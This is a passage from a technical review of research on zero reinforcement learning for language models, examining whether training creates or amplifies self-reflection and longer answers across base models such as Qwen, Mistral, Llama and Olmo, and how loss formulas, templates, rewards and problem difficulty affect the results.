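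Once a model recognises an error, it does about as well as if someone had told it about the error. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when told of a mistake and 20% when left alone. If "Wait," leads it to explicitly acknowledge an error in half its answers, it should be right 40% of the time. Better-trained models explicitly acknowledged an error in a larger share of their answers.

This is good evidence that models can recover from an error before RL, but weaker evidence that they tend to do so unprompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* chooses when the model stops and supplies the first word of doubt, whereas during zero RL the model has to do both itself.

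### Does the checking help?

In their pilot, Liu and colleagues distinguished four kinds of self-reflection in the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sometimes the model confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Other times it changed a right answer to a wrong one, in one case from x = 12 to x = 4, or reflected repeatedly without reaching a valid answer. They call these last two kinds superficial self-reflection.

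They then counted reflective keywords in the right and wrong answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At every temperature, most of the keywords were in wrong answers, and they conclude that base models are prone to superficial reflection. The count doesn't establish this. In the March paper, the same model with the same template solved only 33% of MATH500. If two-thirds of its answers are wrong, most of its keywords would be in wrong answers even if reflection made no difference. Answers that loop also repeat their keywords, which inflates the count for wrong answers.

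Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for R1-Zero. They took the MATH questions on which the model reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 new answers to each, and compared the accuracy of reflective and non-reflective answers to the same question. For nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result. But MATH is easy for R1-Zero, and reflection can't raise accuracy on questions it always gets right, so some of that half may be ties between two perfect scores.

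Even among answers to the same question, reflection can look harmful when it rescues some attempts, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. The results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fit this explanation well. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and examined answers from checkpoints throughout training, so their figures mix the starting models with later versions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of the answers where it changed strategy and 33% of those where it didn't. Adjusting for problem difficulty reduced the gap from about 18 points to about 8.

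They then made the model reconsider every answer, right or wrong, by querying it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Among 320,000 pairs of answers, the second was right and the first wrong in 50,574 cases, and the reverse in 23,500. A second attempt might help a little even without the instruction, but the results suggest that reconsidering has some value. On crossword clues, which the model could rarely answer, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

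Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by changing the model's internal activations. They compared the activations just before the model reflected with those at similar points where it didn't, and used the difference as a direction for steering the model. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards reflection raised its MATH-500 score from 44.8% to 56.8%, without any training, and roughly doubled the length of its answers. Making it continue by inserting the word "wait" tripled the length but raised the score only to 46.0%. The direction may capture more than reflection, perhaps a generally more careful style. Still, the much smaller gain from inserting "wait", despite the longer answers, is another reason to distrust the word.

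Harmful reflection continues after RL begins. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, named it the "Oops Moment". The model reaches a correct result, then reflects needlessly and changes it to a wrong one. The team noticed this while running zero RL on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and describe it as prevalent. In one example, the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check", brought in a condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" that didn't belong in the problem, and finished with the wrong answer.

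These examples come from a model in training, so they don't measure the base model. But the model in the pilot study had received no RL, and it made the same error when it changed x = 12 to x = 4. A reward for the final answer penalises every Oops Moment, because the model loses credit for a problem it had already solved. However, the reward cannot identify the sentence that introduced the error, so it lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the sound reasoning that came first.

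### What reinforcement learning has to work with

The step-zero results rule out the strongest version of the claim that RL creates reflection, which is that base models never check or revise their answers. Even the base model for R1-Zero did this before RL. But the results don't show that RL only makes reflection more frequent. If the base model's reflections are as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, making all of them more frequent wouldn't improve accuracy. RL would have to favour the useful reflections or make the model better at reflecting, and making it better would be more than amplification.

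Liu and colleagues think RL turns a base model's superficial reflection into effective reflection. In a pilot study, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the correct format. The base model already retried different combinations before training, but many of its retries led nowhere. For the first 88 steps, it mainly learned to finish and format its answers, and its long failed attempts became rarer. After that, it retried more, solved more puzzles and wrote longer answers, some of them padded with useless reflection. If they are right, RL does much more than amplify the reflection already present in the base model, but one small model on one puzzle can't establish this in general.

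Knowing that a base model sometimes reflects is also of little use without knowing how often. Qwen2.5-1.5B does so in 0.6% of its answers. At that rate, a group of eight sampled answers contains a reflective one less than 5% of the time, so a short run might miss the habit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" through one base model's pretraining and mid-training, makes a related criticism of the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero work. That work reported that self-verification emerged during zero RL but did not report how often the base model already used the marker.

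Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest model to explain on the amplification view. Before RL training, Zeng and colleagues found verification and backtracking in close to 0% of its answers to olympiad-level problems, while Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed plenty of both. "Close to 0%" could mean one answer in a thousand, which RL could amplify slowly at first, or one in a million, which would leave RL practically nothing to amplify.

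## Do different base models respond differently to the same training?

In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues put ten base models from four families through the same training, which is the most direct way to find out how much the starting model matters. All ten became more accurate, and nine wrote longer answers. But the extra text differed greatly between models, and two that already reflected a lot before training hardly changed how they reasoned.

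### Ten base models and nearly one recipe

The team trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each training iteration, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 1,024 questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues had blamed the length normalisation in GRPO's formula for lengthening wrong answers. The team removed it, so it can't explain the growth in length here.

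The training differed somewhat between models, though. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on easy problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B on a medium set, and the other six on hard ones. Four of the weaker models used a plain prompt, while the rest used Qwen's chat template. The penalty for drifting from the base model was ten times stronger for the two largest models. The team matched problems and prompts to models because a bad match could ruin a run. But a difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, could come from the problems rather than the model.

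This objection doesn't apply to two pairs of models: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B. The models in each pair were trained on the same problems with the same prompt and penalty, so these comparisons are the most trustworthy in the table below. Accuracy is the average over six maths tests, and the last column gives GPT-4o's labels for answers to olympiad-level problems.

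| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Response length | Reasoning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Up, but erratic | Low throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Up | Verification and working through cases up three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Up, from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 | Verification and working through cases up three- to fourfold |
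| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Up | Verification and backtracking up from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Up | Mostly more splitting into subgoals, some more verification |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | Up | Mostly more splitting into subgoals, some more verification |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Up slowly | Strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2% → 56.8% | Up | Not discussed separately |
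| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Up slowly | Strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | No clear growth | Not discussed separately |

The accuracy gains may be slightly understated because the base models used greedy decoding, while the trained models were sampled at temperature 1.0. Sampling usually lowers a base model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, solved one of the thirty AIME problems (3.3%) with greedy decoding but averaged 0.3% when sampled.

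The average also doesn't show where the weakest models improved. Mistral-7B-v0.1 rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, which supplied much of its training data, but its average on the other five tests rose only from 2.1% to 7.3%.

### Answers that never end

Average response length is a poor measure when some answers don't stop on their own. A base model may solve a problem and then start another, or repeat a line until it hits the maximum length. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tracked the clip ratio, which is the share of answers that hit the limit, and the average stopped length, which covers only the answers that end on their own.

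A few very long answers can greatly raise the average length. Suppose 95% of a model's answers end after 600 tokens and 5% run to a limit of 16,000, roughly the one used in these evaluations. The average is then 1,370 tokens, more than double the length of a normal answer. Most models in the study kept their clip ratio below 5% while their stopped length rose steadily, so their answers really did get longer. However, stopped length leaves out any sound solution that needed more tokens than the limit allowed.

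Mistral-7B-v0.1 failed this check. Its clip ratio was high and its stopped length fluctuated. When the researchers read its answers, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. The answers can't all have been gibberish, since the trained model got three-quarters of the GSM8K problems right. Presumably the gibberish was concentrated in the answers that ran on, or in part of the training run. Either way, we can't infer anything about the model's reasoning from the growth in its average length.

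Llama-3.1-8B had the same training and learned to verify more often. It started out stronger, with 39.7% on GSM8K, but Mistral-7B also got enough answers right to learn from. If every question were equally hard, a model that is right 21% of the time would get at least one right answer in about 85% of its groups of eight. Something else about the two base models must matter, and the study doesn't identify it.

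### The models that changed most

A base model that rarely reflects can still train stably under RL and learn to reflect. This doesn't fit the common summary of this research, that Qwen models respond well to RL because they already reflect and other models struggle because they don't. In whichever of the two pairs had more similar outcomes, both models trained stably on the same hard problems. Qwen2.5-32B verified and backtracked about as often after training as before, while Mistral-Small-24B went from almost never doing so to doing so in about half its answers. In one printed example, the trained Mistral model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility" before reaching the right answer.

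Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging "from scratch". If they are right, it is the best evidence so far that RL can create the behaviour, but the starting rate may not have been close to zero. They also list Mistral-Small-24B among three models whose verification rose by a factor of three or four, and a fourfold rise to 50% would start at about 12%. The two descriptions are probably loose readings of the same chart, but if the rate did start at 12%, this is an ordinary case of RL amplifying an existing behaviour.

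The chat template may also have reduced how much the model reflected before training. Mistral-Small-24B answered inside Qwen's template, whose special markers a base model from another company is unlikely to handle well. It still solved 78.6% of GSM8K, so the template didn't ruin its performance, but nobody reports having tried a plainer prompt.

The size of the run also limits what "near 0%" can mean. Each iteration has 8,192 answers, so a habit found in one answer in a thousand would appear about eight times per iteration. A habit found in one answer in a million would appear about once in a hundred iterations, too rarely for training to raise it to 50%. So either Mistral-Small-24B already checked its work on the training problems at a low rate that training could reinforce, or it built the habit gradually from something simpler. The second possibility would count as creating the habit,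 and the behaviour curves alone can't rule it out.

Qwen's lack of change is easier to explain. In the worked example of Models A and B, each round multiplied the odds of reflection by 1.5. After ten rounds, a model that starts with reflection in 80% of its answers gains only 20 percentage points, because it is then close to 100%. One that starts at 1% gains 36 points, and one that starts at 20% gains 74. Amplification therefore predicts the largest change for models that start somewhere in the middle, not for the most reflective ones, provided that reflection helps equally in each. Qwen's reflection may also have been no more accurate than its direct answers, in which case there was no reason for RL to increase it.

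In the smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the behavior that increased most was splitting a problem into subgoals, which became four to five times as common. These models were largely learning to write out the steps, which the larger models already did. Writing out the steps lengthens an answer even if the model never reconsiders its work.

### The growth that may not have happened

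Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest accuracy gain of the ten models, 22 points, and was the only one whose answers didn't clearly get longer. This fits poorly with the account given in January 2025, because SimpleRL-Zero, one of the first projects to report answers getting longer and an "aha moment", used the same model.

Zeng and colleagues retrained the model on hard MATH problems with both PPO and GRPO. Under both, the average length of responses that finished on their own stayed about the same, and changes in the overall average came mostly from changes in the share of responses cut off at the length limit. They suggest that responses didn't grow because the model's context window of about 4,000 tokens leaves little room, and because the model was already good at MATH, so the problems may not have required longer work.

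Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, repeated the SimpleRL-Zero experiment with their own answer checker. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the model didn't use "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" significantly more often. Response length fell, then recovered, but never exceeded the base model's.

The SimpleRL-Zero team attributed the early fall in length to the model no longer writing computer code alongside its prose. But Yeo and colleagues found that answers in plain prose were longer than those with code, and that both kinds got shorter. They also found that the model's measured drift from the base model decreased as length recovered, which suggests that the penalty for drifting was pushing it back towards the base model's longer answers. If so, the recovery was partly a return to the base model's behaviour, even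 though the curve looks like a model learning to think for longer.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since they didn't rerun the training without the penalty. The flat keyword rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because keywords miss much of the checking.

Yeo and colleagues think the main obstacle was size, because a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to develop such abilities quickly. SimpleRL-Zoo, which appeared the following month, counts against this because Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B are about as small, and both began to verify much more. Yeo and colleagues also suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen so many short, MATH-style solutions late in pretraining that it settled into that style, which fits these results better.

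Smaller Qwen models also improved without writing more. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B before and after RL, using 256 answers to each question. Both models gained at least about nine points on MATH-500. Their answers did not change significantly in length and contained fewer reflective keywords.

### One base model, opposite reports

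Reports also conflict about a single base model. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B reflected from the start and hardly changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained the same model in *SRPO* and found little sign of checking early on, then a steady increase.

Some of the disagreement must come from how they counted reflection. The Kuaishou team counted an answer as reflective if it contained any phrase from a list that included "but" and "maybe". If "but" turns up once per 1,000 tokens on average, about 39% of 500-token answers will contain it, compared with 95% of 3,000-token answers. Growth in length alone could therefore produce much of the rise in reflection that the team reports. Still, some of the reflection in their examples is real. In one, the model solves a maths problem in prose and then writes a program to check the result.

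The model may also have started out behaving differently in the two studies. The Kuaishou team used the R1-Zero template, which had worked poorly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If it also worked poorly with the 32-billion-parameter model, the model's early answers would contain little reflection because of the template, not because of its abilities. The Kuaishou run also lasted far longer (over 1,000 steps), had no penalty for drifting from the base model, and used problems chosen to be challenging. Any of these differences could have let the model change more than it did in SimpleRL-Zoo.

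In their comparison between subjects, training on maths alone made this model's answers steadily longer, but training on programming alone barely did, and the model often wrote its code with no reasoning first. Training on a mixture of the two gave limited growth and lower scores than training on maths first and code later. Whether a base model's answers grow longer can therefore depend on the subject it is trained on, which agrees with the covariance rule.

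Newer Qwen models also lengthen their answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) applied zero RL to the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. (This is not the SimpleRL-Zoo team, despite the shared surnames.) Answer length and AIME 2024 accuracy rose together. The 14-billion model wrote much longer answers and finished at 59.7% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for the 8-billion model.

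Unlike ordinary RLVR, the training combined maths and science problems that had checkable answers with everyday requests that a second model graded. The team also raised the maximum length from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens during training, so the model had more and more room to write. The curves show that Qwen3's chains of thought can grow under such a recipe, but not how much of the growth is due to Qwen3.

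### Beyond Qwen, and beyond text

All these companies keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders can't tell what gave a Qwen or Mistral model its habits. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its Olmo models, so they are better suited to this question. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to a 7-billion-parameter base model using about 13,300 maths problems. AIME scores rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that.

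The institute also ran the same RL on two early versions of Olmo's base model that differed in their mid-training data. One version's answers grew longer. The other's stayed about the same length because it had seen too little worked reasoning. This comparison isolates the effect of the base model better than comparing Qwen with Llama, because the two versions had much more in common. It also shows that Olmo's long reasoning did not come from RL alone. The institute deliberately put reasoning traces into the final mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training.

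Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with models that read images as well as text in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL with identical settings. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so this wasn't zero RL. Qwen2.5-VL used reflective words more often than Qwen2-VL throughout, and its answers grew steadily longer on problems stated mostly in text. In two of the four combinations of model and dataset, apparently the two with Qwen2-VL, answers became shorter while accuracy rose.

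Qwen2.5-VL wrote more than Qwen2-VL, but its accuracy improved less. On held-out, mostly textual problems, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 16.0% to an average of 23.4% over training, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 36.0% to 39.8%. Ma and colleagues repeated every run three times and found that response length was sensitive to the random seed, and that the runs diverged late in training. SimpleRL-Zoo reports no repeats of its main runs, so small differences between its length curves may be due to chance.

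### When the reward means nothing

Model families can respond differently even to rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards given at random or for wrong answers. Some Qwen models still improved on maths tests, while models from other families did not.

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so on average it shouldn't favour correct, long or reflective answers. If scores rise anyway, a side effect of the training must be bringing out something already in the model.

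A later explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw test questions during pretraining or mid-training. Training with a meaningless reward could then bring out memorized answers rather than improve reasoning. To check for this in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between its training data and the test questions, then rewarded answers at random. Scores stayed flat or fell.

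That is good evidence that Olmo 3's gains do not come from remembered answers. It is weaker evidence about Qwen, because Olmo differs from Qwen in many ways besides contamination, and non-Qwen models had already failed to benefit from meaningless rewards. But it means that a Qwen model's rising score on a well-known maths test isn't enough to show that RL taught the model anything.

### Length, reflection and accuracy

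Accuracy rose in nearly every run, but the changes that came with it differed between base models. In Mistral-Small-24B, answers also became longer and more reflective. In Qwen2.5-32B, reflection barely changed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, length didn't clearly grow, and in Mistral-7B, the growth was partly gibberish. So higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's answers became longer or more reflective, though researchers often treat all three as signs of the same improvement.

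Part of the gain comes from the model learning to give its answer in a form that the checker can read. The clearest sign is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7% to 78.8% after training on about 8,000 maths problems. Maths problems don't teach law or history, and 31.7% is barely above the 25% that guessing would give, so the base model must have known most of the answers already and failed to state them properly. Zeng and colleagues instead present the increase as generalisation.

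Yeo and colleagues' results include a similar case. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.4% on a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, well below random guessing. After training, it scored 19.7%.

Accuracy can also improve through changes in reasoning that length and keywords don't reflect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on correct answers from the RL-trained version, it reached 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. Both sets contained only correct answers, and the two models' responses were similar in length, so the RL-trained model's answers must have been better in some other way.

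An increase in total response length doesn't necessarily mean that a model is reasoning at greater length. When the Tencent team trained Qwen3 on everyday requests without a length penalty, the thinking part of each response stayed about the same length. The part addressed to the user grew rapidly, probably because the grading model gave longer answers higher scores.

Reflection is the hardest of the three to measure, and length alone can't show whether a model is doing it. For the version of Olmo whose answers didn't grow, Ettinger and colleagues take the flat length curve as evidence that the model wasn't backtracking or checking its answers. They may well be right, but a model can replace a paragraph of unnecessary explanation with a check of its result and still use the same number of tokens.

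## How much of the growth comes from the training set-up?

The prompt, the reward, the choice of problems and the formula that updates the model can all change how long answers get. They also affect some base models differently from others, so training two models identically doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### The length bias in GRPO

At each update, GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity (leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model):

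J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

G is the number of answers to the question, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its score relative to the group. The ratio rᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio more than ε away from 1.

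The problem comes from dividing by |oᵢ|. With 4 right answers out of 16, as in the earlier example, each wrong one scores about −0.6. That works out to a penalty of 0.006 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.0006 per token for one of 1,000 tokens.

Dividing by length makes the push against the longer answer ten times weaker, even though the penalties on each answer's tokens add up to 0.6. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so pushing both answers down equally would mean giving every token in both the full 0.6. If a model's wrong answers include quick guesses and long rambles, GRPO gets rid of the guesses faster, and the remaining wrong answers are longer on average.

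For right answers the effect is reversed, because short ones get a bigger boost. Liu and colleagues, who described the bias in March 2025, concluded that GRPO favours short right answers and long wrong ones. These effects cancel if long and short answers to a question are equally likely to be right, because boosts and penalties then average out to zero at every length, and dividing by length changes nothing. So the bias only matters if length and correctness are related, which depends partly on the base model.

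Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH problems with GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). Answers got longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems and was no less accurate.

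So the bias can explain the later growth in this run, but not the early growth. The run used only one small model. Dr. GRPO also drops a second term, the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from length alone. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both terms also makes the updates noisier.

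PPO's formula does not divide by answer length, but common implementations do. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked, including those of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Open-Reasoner-Zero showed that answers can grow without GRPO, but because its code also divides by length, it did not show that they can grow without GRPO's length bias.

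### Changing the loss can reverse the trend

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested how much wrong answers contribute to the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a number puzzle. Under GRPO, its wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer, while its right answers grew only slightly. When they trained the model only on its own right answers, length stayed roughly flat.

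Training only on right answers is close to the simplified case behind the covariance rule, so the flat curve suggests that this base model's longer answers were no more accurate than its shorter ones. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth under GRPO is a side effect of how it spreads the score over tokens. But the model trained only on right answers solved 54% of the puzzles, compared with 71% under GRPO. Leaving out wrong answers removes useful feedback as well as the bias, so some of the extra length may have helped.

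Other reports disagree about whether the bias lengthens or shortens answers. *DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's averaging fails to suppress bad patterns in long answers, causing an "unhealthy" increase in length. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in a group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, after GRPO training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's loss consistently gave longer answers than GRPO's. It suggests that the model extends its answers to collect a reward at each step, which is hard to believe when the reward depends only on the final answer.

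In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Meituan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model that reads images, under two losses with all other settings the same. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers rather than single tokens. The team thinks that GSPO's clipping, as people usually configure it, discards more wrong answers than right ones, so that right answers dominate the update and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. When the team added a second set of problems that needed more complex reasoning, answers grew longer under GSPO too.

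The Meituan team also trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GSPO and with a version of GSPO that cancels the division by length. Answers averaged 2,611 tokens under GSPO and 3,940 under the corrected version, and average accuracy on four tests was 37.3% and 41.3% respectively. Changing one factor in the loss therefore made the same base model's answers about 50% longer, whereas Dr. GRPO's correction shortened answers. Both results make sense if the bias from dividing by length lengthens answers when wrong ones dominate the update and shortens them when right ones do.

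Averaging over all tokens, as DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo do, has the side effect of giving longer answers more weight. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and right ones 500, a wrong answer carries, on average, twice the weight of a right one with the same size of score. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this a bias. That is debatable, because the true gradient gives every token its answer's full score, so longer answers should carry more weight. But the uneven weighting may still make training less stable.

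Huang and colleagues report that averaging the loss over all tokens worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging it within each answer worked better for Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varying more in length and Qwen3-1.7B's right and wrong answers differing more from each other. The result is shaky, because the accuracy gaps were mostly under 1.5 points and a few went the other way. If it holds, any choice of loss will favor some base models over others.

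### Recovering from a bad template

A template can badly distort the starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 0.0% with the R1-Zero template and 38.2% with no template. The model's developers used question-and-answer pairs from chat data in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they joined each question directly to its answer. If so, a bare question resembles the start of a pretraining text, and any extra wording weakens that resemblance.

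Liu and colleagues then used Dr. GRPO to run RL on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under all three templates. With a suitable set of questions, every version reached about 40%, but they started at 7.9% with the R1-Zero template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with none. The apparent gain from RL was therefore about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending only on the template. Most of the 32 points came from recovering an ability that the template had hidden.

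The template also changed which problems the model could learn from. Under the R1-Zero template, the model plateaued at a lower level when trained on a narrow set of questions. Under Qwen's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose school maths problems are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues infer that RL needs varied questions when the template is badly matched, because it has a lot to rebuild. They infer that easy questions are enough when the match is better, because RL can then strengthen reasoning that already works.

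Prompting alone can produce a similar gain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting a single example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. RL in SimpleRL-Zero raised the same model from 52.4% to 77.2%. The set-ups differ, but a gain of 25 points shouldn't be credited to RL before better prompts have been tested. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the template also significantly changes the scores of Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a maths model.

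*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly brought its MATH-500 score back to what it could already reach without a template. It also found that the model had memorised much of the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from a newer benchmark, the rate was zero for both models.

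Wu and colleagues also trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. With correct rewards, it improved beyond the best they could get from the base model, so RL does more than make up for a bad prompt. Memorisation could affect length as well as accuracy, because a model that has memorised a solution needs less working to reach it. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers didn't clearly grow when SimpleRL-Zoo trained it on MATH.

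### Rewards and problem difficulty

Many RL recipes also reward the model for putting its answer in a fixed format. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues tested a strict version that gave a reward of −1 to any answer without its result in a LaTeX box. Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the format, but later in training its accuracy fell and its answers became much shorter.

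Because of how GRPO scores answers, a strict format hurts a model that rarely follows it. Suppose a model writes eight answers. Two are right but unboxed, and the only boxed answer is wrong. The boxed answer gets a reward of 0 and the other seven get −1. After normalisation, the boxed answer scores about +2.6 and both right answers score about −0.4. The update trains the model to use boxes but also pushes it away from its correct reasoning.

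The choice of problems can also reverse the trend in length. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 problems each. Mistral did worse with harder training problems, and on the hard set its answers grew much longer with no gain in accuracy. Qwen did better with harder training problems and gave longer answers, but on the easy set its answers became shorter.

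Mistral probably produced too few correct answers to learn from. Before training, it solved 4.2% of MATH-500, and the hard training set left out MATH's two easiest levels. Even at 4.2%, about 71% of its groups of eight answers would contain no correct one if all problems were equally hard. GRPO's length bias can't explain the growth, because Zeng and colleagues had removed the division by answer length.

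The number of answers per question also matters. With 4 instead of 8, training Mistral-Small-24B became unstable, and its answers grew rapidly without a matching gain in accuracy. With 32, length was steadier, and after 100 steps accuracy was about 6 points higher than with 8. This is the base model whose growth in checking looked most like a new skill, yet using fewer answers per question could have made its answers longer without making them correspondingly more accurate.

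Even filtering the training problems can add length. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that many RLVR projects remove problems that the model almost always solves, because these provide little signal. The remaining problems tend to need longer solutions, so the model may learn to write long answers on all problems. Keeping some easy problems counteracts this, which is consistent with Qwen2.5-7B's shorter answers on the easy set.

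### When length falls first

In some runs, answers get shorter before they get longer, which can make the later rise look more impressive than it is. The best-known case is SimpleRL-Zero, where Zeng and colleagues attributed the early fall to Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer mixing code into its answers. That probably explains only part of the fall, since prose answers also got shorter in a later repeat of the experiment, and code eventually became more common again.

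Repetition may also affect how much growth is measured. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition, as did about 40% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. An answer stuck in a loop may never state a result, so a correctness reward would discourage it. Suppose 80% of answers end after 600 tokens and 20% loop until a limit of 4,096. The average is about 1,300 tokens, and removing the loops cuts it to 600 without changing the other answers. If answers then grew to an average of 900 tokens, that would be a 50% rise from the low point, but the average would still be below where it started.

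Both explanations involve the base model, but neither depends on whether it reflects on its own reasoning. A model that starts with more unwanted behaviours for training to remove will show a deeper dip in chain-of-thought length and a larger recovery.

### Which differences between base models survive?

The training set-up doesn't explain all the differences between base models. In SimpleRL-Zoo, DeepSeek-Math-7B's main run used the same easy problems as the test on Qwen2.5-7B, and apparently the same prompt, loss and drift penalty. DeepSeek's answers became about four times as long, while Qwen's got shorter. Zeng and colleagues don't draw out this comparison, but the training was the same as far as anyone can tell, so the base models must account for the opposite trends.

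But this doesn't show that their reflective habits were responsible, because the cause could be how hard the problems were for each model. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.2% of GSM8K and DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 28.4%, so the easy set was easy only for Qwen. Researchers can't fully control for this, because models of different ability need different problems to face the same difficulty.

The differences within SimpleRL-Zoo's two matched pairs also remain after accounting for the training set-up. However, easier problems might have narrowed the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, because Mistral did so badly with hard ones.

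In the other pair, Qwen's template may have exaggerated the rise in Mistral-Small-24B's checking, but it doesn't explain why the model ended up checking about half its answers. These problems affect the comparison between two versions of Olmo the least.

Other comparisons, such as the one between the main runs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are too confounded to show much about the base model's effect. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used code with the length bias, so their growth in length isn't a reliable measure of what Qwen2.5 contributed. Growth under GRPO is also an unreliable measure of the base model's contribution for a Llama model that Liu and colleagues gave extra maths pretraining, because Dr. GRPO curbed that growth.

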